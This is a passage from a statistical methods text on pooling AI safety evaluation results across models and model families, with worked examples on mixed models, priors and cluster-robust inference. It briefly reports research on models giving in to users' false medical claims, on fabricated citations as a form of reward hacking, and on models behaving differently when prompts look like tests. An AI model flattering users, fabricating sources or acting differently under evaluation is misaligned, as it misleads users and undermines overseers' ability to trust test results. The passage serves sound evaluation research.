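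Direction counts don't account for chance error. Ma and colleagues treat a balanced split as direct evidence that a signal plays opposite roles, however precise the estimates are. But a feature with no effect in any configuration would also produce a roughly even split by chance. Evidence that the error rate matters in opposite ways has to come from the size of the variation. An I² of 69.4% with 119 configurations implies a Q of about 386, compared with about 118 expected from chance alone, so there are real differences. If the true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, about a fifth of the estimates would still have the opposite sign to the true effect, though the share would be smaller among estimates far enough from zero to be counted.

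The reversals are probably weak, too. If each configuration made about 500 attempts and half succeeded, the standard error of an effect would be about 0.05, and an I² of 69.4% would correspond to a τ of about 0.08. Most true effects would then lie between −0.15 and 0.16. Even at the edge of that range, the successful attempt has the lower error rate in only 58% of pairs, compared with 66% for run length in the average configuration. This rough calculation suggests that error rate is a poor predictor in almost every configuration, as well as an inconsistent one.

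Ma and colleagues then asked whether the framework or the language model accounts for the differences. They used meta-regression, which explains differences between effects by features of the configurations. For the effect of run length, the framework explained 64% of the between-configuration variance and the family of the language model explained 10%. The framework's figure is inflated, because a regression with 43 categories will fit some noise. When they shuffled the framework labels at random, the labels still explained 33% of the variance on average over the 13 features, and 45% or more in one shuffle out of twenty. The 64% for run length is well above these figures, and it stayed between 53% and 80% when they left out each framework in turn. So the framework probably matters for run length, but it explains only about 31 percentage points more of the variance than shuffled labels do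 on average.

The effects of frameworks and language models are also hard to separate, because most frameworks appear with only one family of language models. Ma and colleagues partly address this with three language models that each ran in six to eight frameworks. The same model took a very different mix of actions from one framework to another. This supports the idea that frameworks shape what agents do, but it is less direct evidence about which habits lead to success.

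For the error rate, the framework explained 35.5%, no better than shuffled labels. Ma and colleagues suggest that errors are a bad sign in agents that explore at length but a sign of persistence in agents that repeatedly edit and test. This is plausible, but their regressions don't confirm it. They acknowledge that configurations may instead be solving different bugs, whose difficulty affects both the errors and the outcome. Only an experiment could settle this. In the one they tried, on 14 tasks, an agent made to search for the fault again after an error solved three tasks instead of two.

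## Hierarchical models fitted to the raw responses

The methods so far pool results in two stages. The analyst first reduces each model's responses to an effect estimate and a standard error, then averages the estimates. A one-stage analysis instead fits a single regression to every yes-or-no response from every model. It needs no continuity correction for models that never fail, and it can account for all the models having answered the same prompts.

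### The regression and its terms

The usual one-stage method is a logistic mixed model, a regression that predicts the log-odds of an unsafe response:

log-odds of an unsafe response = μ + family term + model term + prompt term

Here μ is the log-odds for a typical model on a typical prompt. The family term covers what models in the same family share, and the model term covers how one model differs from the rest of its family. The prompt term is high for prompts that draw unsafe responses from nearly every model, so it resembles difficulty in item response theory. Statisticians call these terms random because the regression treats each set as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's variance. Without a family term, the variance of the model terms is τ².

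To estimate a contrast, such as the effect of the sentence about a manager's approval, the analyst adds another piece:

\+ (β + the model's own deviation) × condition

The condition is 1 when the prompt contains the sentence and 0 when it doesn't. β is the average effect, and the deviations, known as random slopes, let the effect differ between models. Many published analyses leave out the random slopes. They can still give each model its own failure rate, but they assume that the sentence shifts every model's log-odds by the same amount, which makes them common-effect analyses of the contrast.

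An analyst can also give each model a separate, unconstrained coefficient, known as a fixed effect. Bonás and colleagues did this in a supplementary regression and lost three of their 30 models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had no harmful outcomes, so their best-fitting coefficients were infinitely low. Random terms would have kept all three, because they are drawn from a bell curve, which makes extremely low values implausible. However, fixed effects suit claims about particular models. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusions, uses fixed effects for the chatbots and random terms for the personas and conversations.

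### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model also produces an estimate for each AI model, which combines that model's own data with what the other models suggest. Suppose the true effects have a mean of 8.5 points and a variance τ² of 40.2, the REML figures for the six models. Before any testing, the best guess for a new model is 8.5, with variance τ². Testing gives an estimate with variance SE². Weighting both by the inverse of their variances, as in ordinary pooling, gives the model's own estimate a weight of:

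(1/SE²) / (1/SE² + 1/τ²) = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

The rest of the weight goes to the group mean. *PEBS* (2026) applies this formula to human annotators and traces it to the James-Stein estimator.

The sixth model had an effect of 20 points and a standard error of 1, so its weight is 40.2/41.2, or 98%, and its estimate drops only to 19.7. Suppose testers also try the manager's sentence on a seventh model, with only 20 prompts, and find the same effect of 20 points but a standard error of about 10. The seventh model's weight is 40.2/140.2, or 29%, so its estimate drops to 11.8. Its standard error falls from 10 to 5.4.

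Partial pooling reduces the average error over all the models, but it is least accurate for unusual ones. If the seventh model's true effect is 20 points, the pooled estimate of 11.8 makes it look ordinary. Testers who are screening for dangerous models should therefore report the raw estimate as well, and run more prompts on any model whose raw estimate looks bad. Shrinking the estimate toward the mean makes sense only if the new model is exchangeable with the others.

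Partial pooling can change conclusions as well as estimates. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a paper on ending evaluations early, estimated an effect in nine settings. When the settings were analyzed separately, six estimates supported the conclusion that the effect was negligible, and three were inconclusive. After partial pooling, all nine supported it. The added certainty in those three came from the other settings, so it depends on the nine being comparable. One way to check this is to compare how well the pooled and separate models predict held-out data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five laboratory tasks, used such cross-validation to choose a partially pooled analysis.

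### Prompts that every model shares

Two-stage pooling assumes that the models' chance errors are unrelated, which is wrong when they all answer the same prompts. The size of the problem is easiest to see in percentage points. Write each response as the overall rate plus a model term, a prompt term and a residual, which includes the randomness of the answer and any special reaction of that model to that prompt. Averaging over all the models averages the model terms and the residuals, but every model has the same prompt terms, so those average out only over prompts. The variance of the grand mean is therefore:

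(model variance / number of models) + (prompt variance / number of prompts) + (residual variance / number of responses)

Suppose the overall failure rate is 20%, and the standard deviation is 10 points for the model terms and 20 points for the prompt terms. A yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 20% has a total variance of 1,600 squared points, which leaves 1,100 for the residual. The table compares the correct standard error with the one from treating all responses as independent.

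| Models | Prompts | Responses | Standard error if independent | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 3.9 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.13 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.13 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.13 | 1.2 |

With 100 prompts, the standard error cannot fall below 2 points, however many models the testers add. A two-stage random-effects analysis does not account for this limit. For 100 models and 100 prompts, it would give a standard error of about 1.05 points, less than half the correct figure.

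The prompt term matters only for claims about prompts that weren't tested, just as the model term matters only for claims about other models. A contrast between conditions cancels much of the prompt term. But if the manager's sentence works better with some requests than others, the average effect still depends on which requests the testers chose, so the regression needs random slopes for prompts as well as for models.

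Judges also add terms to the hierarchical model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates the variance of benchmark scores into parts for the system under test, the item, the judge and their combinations, and finds that adding items doesn't reduce the part that comes from a judge favouring particular systems. Only adding judges reduces that part, and a study with a single judge can't measure it.

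### Medical sycophancy

*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) fitted random terms for questions and models to data from a large safety experiment. Five open-weight models received 500 medical questions, each paired with a false claim that the user endorsed. The user claimed to be a physician, nurse, medical student or layperson, and cited no evidence, one fabricated study or a fabricated expert consensus. The false claim came either with the question or as a challenge after the model had answered correctly, and the system prompt sometimes contained the right answer. Ten repetitions of each combination gave 1.2 million trials. The models adopted the false claim in 6.99% of eligible trials when the user challenged an earlier answer, and in 2.53% when the claim came with the question.

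In the regression on both kinds of trial, the standard deviation of the log-odds was 2.90 for questions and 1.45 for models. An increase of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 18 for a question and by 4.3 for a model. With spreads this wide, the average rate can differ greatly from the rate implied by μ. An average rate of 7% would correspond to only about 0.4% for a typical model on a typical question, because a minority of questions account for most of the failures.

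Ping and colleagues conclude that sycophancy varies more across questions than across models. The choice of questions clearly matters, since the sycophancy rate was 16.6% on the 45 questions about epidemiology and risk factors and between 1.8% and 5.5% in the other four categories. The comparison with models is less certain because it uses only five of them. With so few, the true standard deviation across models could easily be 40% lower than the estimate or almost three times as high, so it might be anywhere from about 0.9 to 4.2.

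Models add more error to the average than questions do, even though the spread across questions is larger. The question variance of 8.41 is divided by the 500 questions, which gives 0.017, while the model variance of 2.10 is divided by the 5 models, which gives 0.42. Another 500 questions would hardly improve the estimate for models in general. In a study of 100 models on 20 questions, the questions would instead contribute 0.42 and the models 0.02.

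The regressions have no random slopes, which affects one of the main findings. When the user challenged an earlier answer, citing one fabricated study appeared to reduce sycophancy, with an odds ratio of 0.63 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.65). But the sycophancy rate rose in Qwen2.5-72B, from 7.9% to 12.6%. It fell in the other four models, most in Mistral-Small-24B (from 14.8% to 4.6%) and least in GPT-OSS-120B (from 0.65% to 0.45%).

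A rough two-stage calculation from these published rates treats the five models' log odds ratios as draws from a distribution. It gives an average odds ratio of 0.62, almost the same as the regression's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 1.54. So although the fabricated study made most of these five models more resistant, the data don't establish that it would do so in a sixth model.

### HiBayES

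*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the best-known framework for one-stage analysis of AI evaluations. It uses Bayesian hierarchical models, which combine the data with prior distributions for every unknown quantity to produce a posterior distribution. The posterior gives the plausibility of each value given the data. The levels are nested, so each model's overall ability varies around a general mean, its ability in a domain such as coding varies around its overall ability, and its ability on one benchmark varies around its ability in that domain.

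Luettgau and colleagues first consider a single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. Averaging over all the questions would give about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, whereas the hierarchical estimate lies midway between the two domain scores. They count this as an advantage of their method. They acknowledge that simply averaging the two domain scores would also fix the imbalance, but argue that this average has no reliable standard error. However, two domains are too few for any method to show much about how the model would do in a third.

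The next case compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks. Ordinary t-tests found that GPT-4o did better on two of them, and the hierarchical analysis gave the same result. This is expected because, with hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark, the models' own data get nearly all the weight. The analysis has no term for individual questions, so it doesn't use the fact that both models answered the same ones.

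Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as equivalent when one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is a bad rule because a model tested on very few prompts has a wide interval that can easily contain a well-tested model's narrow one. Analysts would then call the two equivalent because one was poorly measured. A better test is to compute an interval for the difference between the models and check whether it excludes every difference large enough to matter.

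The final case is the most useful for safety testing. Four models attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, usually about ten times each at a given setting. Most tasks were either always or never solved. Under an ordinary binomial model with a 50% chance of success, ten attempts would all turn out the same way only 0.2% of the time. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial distribution, which gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution that can have peaks near 0 and 1. If both parameters of the beta distribution are 0.25, it has two strong peaks and the average success rate is still 50%, but all ten attempts turn out the same way 55% of the time.

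The beta-binomial version fitted the GAIA data best. Safety data often show the same correlation between repeated answers, because a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again. A logistic mixed model can account for this correlation in much the same way, with a random term for each combination of model and prompt. An analysis that uses neither method treats ten identical answers to the same prompt as ten independent observations.

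Luettgau and colleagues also use this comparison as evidence that more reasoning effort improves performance. That inference is weaker, because their null version lacked both the reasoning term and the beta-binomial distribution, and either could explain the better fit. The estimated effects of reasoning effort are more direct evidence. They were positive for o3-mini at every difficulty level and for o1 on all but the hard tasks.

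### Priors when there are few models

The prior on τ matters most when there are few models, because the data then provide little information about how much models differ. Luettgau and colleagues mostly use half-normal priors, which are bell curves cut off at zero. In their comparison of two models, the prior on τ has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which implies a 95% chance that τ is below 0.2.

The next table shows what different values of τ imply when the typical failure rate is 20%. The last two columns describe a model that fails on 10 of 20 prompts.

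| τ on the log-odds scale | Range of 95% of models' true rates | Weight on the model's own data | Estimate after partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 17% to 23% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 9% to 40% | 56% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 3% to 64% | 83% | 44% |
| 1.45 | 1% to 81% | 91% | 47% |

With τ at 0.1, a model that failed half its tests gets an estimate of 21%. The value in the bottom row is Ping and colleagues' estimate for their five models, which a prior with a scale of 0.1 would treat as practically impossible. Thousands of responses can outweigh such a prior, but Luettgau and colleagues recommend their framework especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where the prior could largely determine the result. A scale of about 1 is a more sensible starting point for failure rates, and contrasts need a smaller one. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before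 fitting, which would reveal whether a prior rules out realistic differences. With few models, the analyst should also show the result under two or three priors.

A prior on the mean can be even more influential. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives an example in which a hierarchical analysis appears to succeed where a bootstrap that resamples the test questions fails. Two simulated models, A and B, take three tests with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both have a true accuracy of 50% on every test, except that B has a true accuracy of 52.5% on the smallest. On that test, B gets 115 questions right and A gets 100. They tie on the other two.

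The bootstrap interval for A's average accuracy minus B's is −5.9 to 1.0 points, which doesn't show which model is better. The hierarchical interval is −2.1 to −0.3, which puts B ahead. But Longjohn and colleagues had given A a prior centred on 50% and B one centred on 52.5%, each worth about 4,000 questions of evidence, so the analysis favoured B on all three tests before it used any data. If B had also scored 100 out of 200, making the data identical for the two models, the interval would still be roughly −2.1 to −0.3. B's lead therefore comes mainly from the priors rather than the hierarchical structure. When Longjohn and colleagues used very broad priors on 19 image-recognition tasks, the two methods gave nearly the same results. The best model's average accuracy was 68.0% by both, with intervals of 67.8% to 68.1% from the bootstrap and 67.7% to 68.2% from the hierarchical analysis.

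### Variances stuck at zero

Analysts who don't use priors face a different problem with small rosters, because the best-fitting estimate of a variance is often exactly zero even when the true variance isn't. Software reports this as a singular fit. Suppose a roster has three families of four models each, and the standard deviation between families is half the standard deviation within them. The usual estimate of the family variance will be zero in about 38% of such studies. Even if the two standard deviations are equal, it will be zero in about 18%. An analyst who accepts the zero will conclude that families don't differ and report standard errors that are too small.

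Random slopes are also often hard to estimate. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of translation by language models, tried model-specific effects, got singular fits and reported the simpler version without them. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this simplification when a fit fails to converge. But the simpler regression assumes that these effects are the same for every model, and the data are too sparse to check that assumption.

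*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Naboulsi put 900 questions to 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from three model families. In checkpoints that had been through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, asking for citations raised the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. In checkpoints that had not been post-trained, it lowered the estimated share from 9% to 0.8%.

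The main regression had random intercepts for questions and for models within families, but no random slopes. It estimated the difference between the two effects at 4.62 on the log-odds scale (standard error 0.37). A fuller version with random slopes gave 5.61 (standard error 0.75), but the fit was singular, which Naboulsi attributes to having only three families. The difference is large enough to remain clearly above zero despite the doubled standard error, but a smaller one might not. Naboulsi chose the simpler version in advance, reasoning that slopes estimated from so few families are unstable, and reported both so readers can see how much the results depend on that choice.

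Another solution is to use a prior that makes a variance of exactly zero unlikely. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automated grading, refitted its most complex regression with Bayesian methods for this reason. The variance estimate then depends on the prior where the data provide too little information, so the prior's scale needs as much care as in the table above.

### Checking that the fit worked

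Both kinds of software search for an answer by trial and error and can stop in the wrong place. Bayesian programs usually run four separate chains of random samples, and the R-hat statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. R-hat should be very close to 1, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) required a value below 1.01. Luettgau and colleagues also check that the samples contain enough independent information and that the program reports few or no divergences, which are signs that the program has trouble exploring part of the distribution.

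Non-Bayesian programs issue a warning when the search ends before meeting their criterion. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) got this warning for some regressions but used the results because they only narrowly missed the criterion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), a re-analysis of a maths benchmark, did a stronger check by refitting a problematic regression with every search method in the package, and found that the estimates stayed consistent.

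Faster approximations can make a result look too certain. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used one to analyse how models behave when a prompt looks like a test, and warns that it understates the chance of extreme values in small samples. This is partly why the approximation gave a narrower interval than clustered standard errors did.

A successful search means the program has fitted the regression, but the regression may still not suit the data. The analyst can check this by simulating new responses from the fitted regression and comparing them with the real ones. If a model always or never fails on far more prompts in the real data than in the simulated data, the regression needs an extra term.

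### When two-stage pooling is good enough

With a few hundred prompts per model and a reasonable number of failures on each, the two approaches should give nearly the same pooled contrast. Each model's estimated log odds ratio is then roughly normally distributed, so an estimate and a standard error summarise it well. Two-stage pooling is easier to check, shows every model in a forest plot, and lets effects differ between models by default. A one-stage regression without random slopes can do worse, as in the sycophancy study. Two-stage pooling is also the only option when a paper reports only summaries.

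The one-stage approach is worth the extra work when many models have few or no failures, or when different models answered different prompts. It also helps with absolute failure rates on shared prompts, but resampling the prompts is simpler. The analyst keeps all the models' responses to each prompt together and recomputes the average rate for each resample. In the example with 100 models and 100 prompts, the variance of these averages would be about 4.1 squared points. Adding the model variance divided by the number of models, which is 1 squared point, gives 5.1. The square root of this is the correct standard error, 2.3 points.

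## Why related models count for less than their number

The last standard error, 2.3 points, was calculated as if the 100 models were unrelated, and so was every earlier pooled mean without a family term. AI models in the same set are rarely unrelated. If they are related, the pooled mean looks more precise than it is, and adding more models of the same kind makes the problem worse.

### How models come to be related

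Most new models inherit training data or initial weights from existing ones, as Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri point out in *PhyloLM* (2024). A developer may release one design in several sizes, which other groups then fine-tune. Developers also train models on a stronger model's outputs (distillation), which can pass habits from one company's model to another's. In safety training, a company is also likely to use similar rules about what to refuse for all its models.

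These links overlap, so models can be grouped in more than one way. In Nakao and Takemoto's study, Med42 and OpenBioLLM are separate medical projects built on Llama 3, while the Aloe models come from one project but are built on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. An analyst could group the Aloe models together or each with its base model. If late training shapes safety more than architecture does, as Al Hasan and Biswas conclude, grouping by project makes more sense, but it is worth trying both.

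The groups are also uneven, as in *K2-Horizon*, where one laboratory supplied most of the models.

### The effective number of models

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in each neighbourhood, and they account for it with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the design effect to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. It applies to families of models as it does to repeated prompts, where m is the number of models in each family and ρ is the correlation between the effects of two models in the same family. ρ is also the share of the variance between models that comes from differences between families. With 40 models in 8 families of 5 and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 40 models therefore give about as much information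 as 13 independent ones, and the correct standard error is √3, or about 1.7, times the one calculated as if all 40 were independent.

The formula holds only when all families are the same size. For a plain average over N models in families of any size, the effective number is N²/(ρΣn² + (1 − ρ)N), where n is the size of each family.

| Roster | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 models, one from each of 8 families | 8 | 8 | 8 |
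| 40 models, 8 families of 5 | 22.2 | 13.3 | 9.5 |
| 80 models, 8 families of 10 | 28.6 | 14.5 | 9.8 |
| 40 models, 20 families of 2 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 40 models, one family of 19 and seven of 3 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 4.6 |

With ρ at 0.5, doubling the number of models in each family adds the equivalent of about one independent model, and adding more models from the same eight families can never raise the effective total above 16. Spreading the original 40 models over 20 families doubles the effective total.

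In the last row, the plain average of 40 models gives less information than an average of eight models from different families, because one family gets nearly half the weight. Giving each family equal weight would raise the effective number from 6.9 to 12.3, but the result would then be an average over families rather than models.

The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. Models in one family can differ widely, as the Gemma generations did. The correlation may also differ between outcomes. Models from one developer could have similar failure rates and still respond differently to the sentence about a manager's approval, so an analyst who pools contrasts needs the correlation between contrasts rather than between failure rates.

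The design effect applies when the 40 models are meant to represent others, including models from other families. It doesn't matter to someone who only wants to describe the models in the study. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and others showing that the need to allow for clusters depends on how the data were sampled, not just on whether members of a cluster are alike.

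### Similar averages and shared failures

Two models that each fail on 40 of 200 prompts might fail on the same 40 or on 80 different ones. If their failures were unrelated, they would share about eight failed prompts. The design effect for families depends on how similar the models' averages are. The overlap between their failures matters for other purposes, such as working out how much error the choice of prompts adds, whether a panel of judges is better than one, or how likely several models are to fail at once.

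The two kinds of correlation are easy to confuse because researchers put both into Kish's formula. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The panel was therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes, and adding similarly correlated models could not raise this above 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

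This is good evidence against relying on large panels of judges, but it doesn't mean that nine models provide only two models' worth of evidence about the average error rate of models in general. Even if all nine got the same hard items wrong, their error rates could vary as widely as those of nine unrelated models.

The calculation can also mislead when it uses the correlation between models' answers instead of their errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software packages and concluded from the correlation between their answers that they were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. This method treats agreement as redundancy even when the models agree because they are right, so it would count five perfect classifiers as one.

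Even for the same two models, the correlation between their chance errors depends on how the score is calculated. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured how closely these errors move together when the questions change. Across 12 model families on a public leaderboard, the median correlation was 0.71 within families and 0.50 between models from different providers. They also trained five variants of one small Qwen model and tested them on two benchmarks. The correlation was 0.90 when all questions were pooled, but 0.46 when the two benchmarks were averaged with equal weight. The smaller benchmark had only 9% of the questions but accounted for 91% of the chance error in that average, and the variants' results agreed much less on it. The correlation for the average rose from 0.46 to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects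 in the larger benchmark instead of single questions. An analyst who borrows a correlation from another study should therefore check that it describes the same quantity.

### What studies of correlated errors have found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known evidence that models make the same mistakes. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

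In the Hugging Face data, a shared developer raised agreement on errors by 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when different companies made them. A model's declared family is an imperfect guide to which models share its errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

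The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates how related the models are. Some questions have one very tempting wrong answer, which unrelated models could both choose. Others may have a mistake in the answer key, so two models that both answer correctly are marked as making the same error. That would affect accurate models most, since they make few real errors, and might explain part of the link with accuracy.

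*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026), a study of 38 models, partly deals with this by estimating chance agreement from the wrong answers that other models gave to the same questions. Tieman and Markou wanted to predict which pairs of models would fail together without looking at the failures. For each pair, they collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better the two models' answers compressed together than separately, after adjusting for length and mix of characters. Pairs that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12), holding accuracy and similarity of meaning constant. It shrank to −0.13 and −0.11 with two stronger measures of meaning, so the association is real but modest.

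Their 703 pairs of models also count for less than 703 independent pairs would, because each of the 38 models is in 37 of them. About 59% of the variation in their measure comes from individual models rather than particular pairs. By their formula, an average over all 703 pairs would be only about as precise as one over 32 independent pairs. They therefore computed each benchmark's interval by resampling models.

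Tieman and Markou compare their measure with PhyloLM, which infers how models are related from the text they generate. Yax and colleagues adapted the method from genetics, treating a fragment of text as a gene and the first four characters of a model's continuation as a variant of that gene. PhyloLM collects 32 continuations of each of 128 fragments, calculates how often two models produce the same variants, and builds a family tree from the resulting distances. Across 111 open and 45 closed models, the trees largely matched the known families.

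On the 30 models that were still available, PhyloLM's distance had no clear association with shared wrong answers once accuracy was held constant (0.02, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.07). This is weak evidence against an effect of lineage, because PhyloLM works best when a model simply continues a text, and Tieman and Markou could reach the models only through chat services, where the first four characters are mostly the opening of a reply. Kim and colleagues, who used declared developers and architectures, found that lineage mattered. Both studies of shared errors used questions with right and wrong answers, so these links could be much stronger or weaker for harmful requests.

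### Accounting for families

The most direct remedy is to add a family term to the hierarchical model. The analysis then estimates the within-family correlation from the data and gives each model in a large family less weight. Nakao and Takemoto used a regression of this kind to separate the influence of family from those of size and release date. But a single family term treats all members as equally related, whether they are two fine-tuned copies of one model or models released three years apart.

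Linguists have the same difficulty with related languages. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, notes that family terms treat Spanish as equally related to Portuguese and Greek. In one of his examples, the number of speakers and the number of distinct sounds correlate at 0.39 across 1,182 languages if the languages count as independent. With family terms, the correlation is 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them, so the overall figure reflects differences between families. Differences between model families could likewise produce a correlation between model size and safety.

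Cluster-robust variance estimation requires no assumption about how models in a family are related. The analyst adds up each family's deviations from the overall mean before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other. When families are equal in size, this amounts to treating the family averages as the data. Suppose eight families of five models have average failure rates of 8%, 12%, 14%, 18%, 20%, 24%, 30% and 34%. The mean is 20% and the standard deviation of the family averages is 8.9 points, so the standard error is 8.9/√8 = 3.2 points. If models within each family had a standard deviation of 8.2 points, treating all 40 models as independent would give a standard error of only 1.8 points.

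When one developer uses several base models and several developers share a base model, the analyst can calculate the variance with models grouped by developer, add the variance with models grouped by base model, and subtract the variance with models grouped by both. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb describe this method in *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, but warn that its theory is still developing.

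Resampling whole developers gives similar results. With eight developers, the analyst draws eight at random with replacement, keeps all the models from each, recomputes the mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The variance of these means is too small by an eighth with eight developers and by a quarter with four. Desai and colleagues used this method for correlations between benchmarks.

Keeping one model per family is simpler still, but it wastes data unless families are very uniform. In the table, it cuts the effective number of models from 13.3 to 8 when the correlation within families is 0.5, but only from 9.5 to 8 when the correlation is 0.8. The choice of model also changes what the average measures, since an average over each developer's newest model may differ from one over each developer's most popular model. The method works well as a check on a fuller analysis if the analyst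 repeats it with many random choices of model.

Evolutionary biologists replace family labels with a matrix that gives the expected correlation for every pair. Suppose models A and B correlate at 0.9 and model C is unrelated to either. The most precise average gives A and B 26% of the weight each and C 49%, and the three count as 2.05 independent models. Jäger derives such a matrix from a tree of languages, in which the correlation between two languages falls as the path between them gets longer. The matrix fitted his data much better than family terms alone.

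The approach is promising for AI models, but it should stay a secondary analysis because it has not been tested enough. A tree cannot represent distillation between families, just as Jäger's tree leaves out borrowing between neighbouring languages. The distances also have to predict similarity in the outcome under study, which is worth checking first because PhyloLM failed to predict shared errors.

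### Why few families make robust methods unreliable

Cluster-robust methods estimate the variance from the differences between families, so eight families give them only eight numbers to work with, however many models each family contains. As with a pooled mean from a handful of models, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side is then too narrow. If family averages follow a bell curve and families are equal in size, a nominal 5% test will give a false positive about 9% of the time with eight families and 14% with four. Using a t-distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of families minus one corrects this. For eight families, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.36, and the interval in the example runs from 12.5% to 27.5%.

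Didenko and colleagues cite a conventional minimum of about 50 clusters, which few sets of AI models could meet. A simple average over families of equal size needs fewer, but even 50 may not be enough if one family is very large. MacKinnon and colleagues explain that the theory fails when a single cluster dominates the sample.

In the roster with one family of 19 models and seven families of 3, the large family pulls the overall mean toward itself, so its own deviation looks small. With a correlation of 0.5, the usual cluster-robust formula therefore gives on average only 53% of the true variance. The jackknife, which drops each family in turn and measures how far the mean moves, gives 104%. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) also found jackknife methods remarkably robust to uneven clusters in simulations. But about 80% of the jackknife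 variance in this roster comes from one number, the gap between the large family and the rest. Any single estimate could therefore be badly wrong, and no formula can fix that, because there is only one large family.

### What four or eight families can support

With four families, the t multiplier is 3.18. If their averages had the same mean and spread as in the example, the interval would run from about 6% to 34%. The estimate of how much families differ would be even less precise, since the true standard deviation could be 40% lower than estimated or nearly four times as high. A report on four families should show each family's result and make no claim about families in general.

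Four model families are too few to establish even the direction of an effect, which is easier to establish than its size. Suppose the manager's sentence raises the average rate of harmful answers in all four. If increases and decreases were equally likely, the rates in all four families would move in the same direction one time in eight. That chance first falls below 5% with six families, and it is under 1% with eight. Results from eight families can therefore support a claim that an effect usually goes in one direction, and they can provide a rough estimate of its average.

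The standard error is smaller if the question is only about a small group of developers. Suppose ten developers matter and the eight families come from eight of them. The missing two add little uncertainty, so the standard error in the example falls from 3.2 points to about 1.8. Half of the remaining variance comes from the choice of models within families. The lower figure applies only to those ten developers at the time of the test, and a new developer could still fall well outside the range.

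## Claims about model classes and trends over time

Readers of a cross-model study usually want a comparison more than an average, such as whether open-weight models fail more often than proprietary ones, or whether this year's models are safer than last year's. Nobody assigns models to developers, sizes or release dates at random, so a difference between two groups can have several causes at once.

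### Meta-regression

Meta-regression adds explanatory variables to a random-effects analysis. To study a trend, the analyst replaces the pooled mean with a line:

observed effect of a model = intercept + slope × release date + the model's deviation + sampling error

The slope for release date is the change in the average effect per year. The variance of the deviations, τ², now covers only the differences that release date doesn't explain, and each model still gets a weight of 1/(v + τ²). To compare classes, the analyst uses a variable that equals 1 for proprietary models and 0 for open-weight ones, and the slope is then the difference between the two classes' average effects. Ma and colleagues used the same method to ask whether frameworks or language models explain the differences between coding agents.

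A regression can include several variables, but it estimates their separate effects less precisely when they are correlated. If date and size correlate at 0.8 across the models, the standard error of each slope is 1.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.95, it is 3.2 times as large.

### Slopes within and between families

Suppose three developers each release three models, a year apart, with these failure rates:

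| Family | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 62% | 64% | | |
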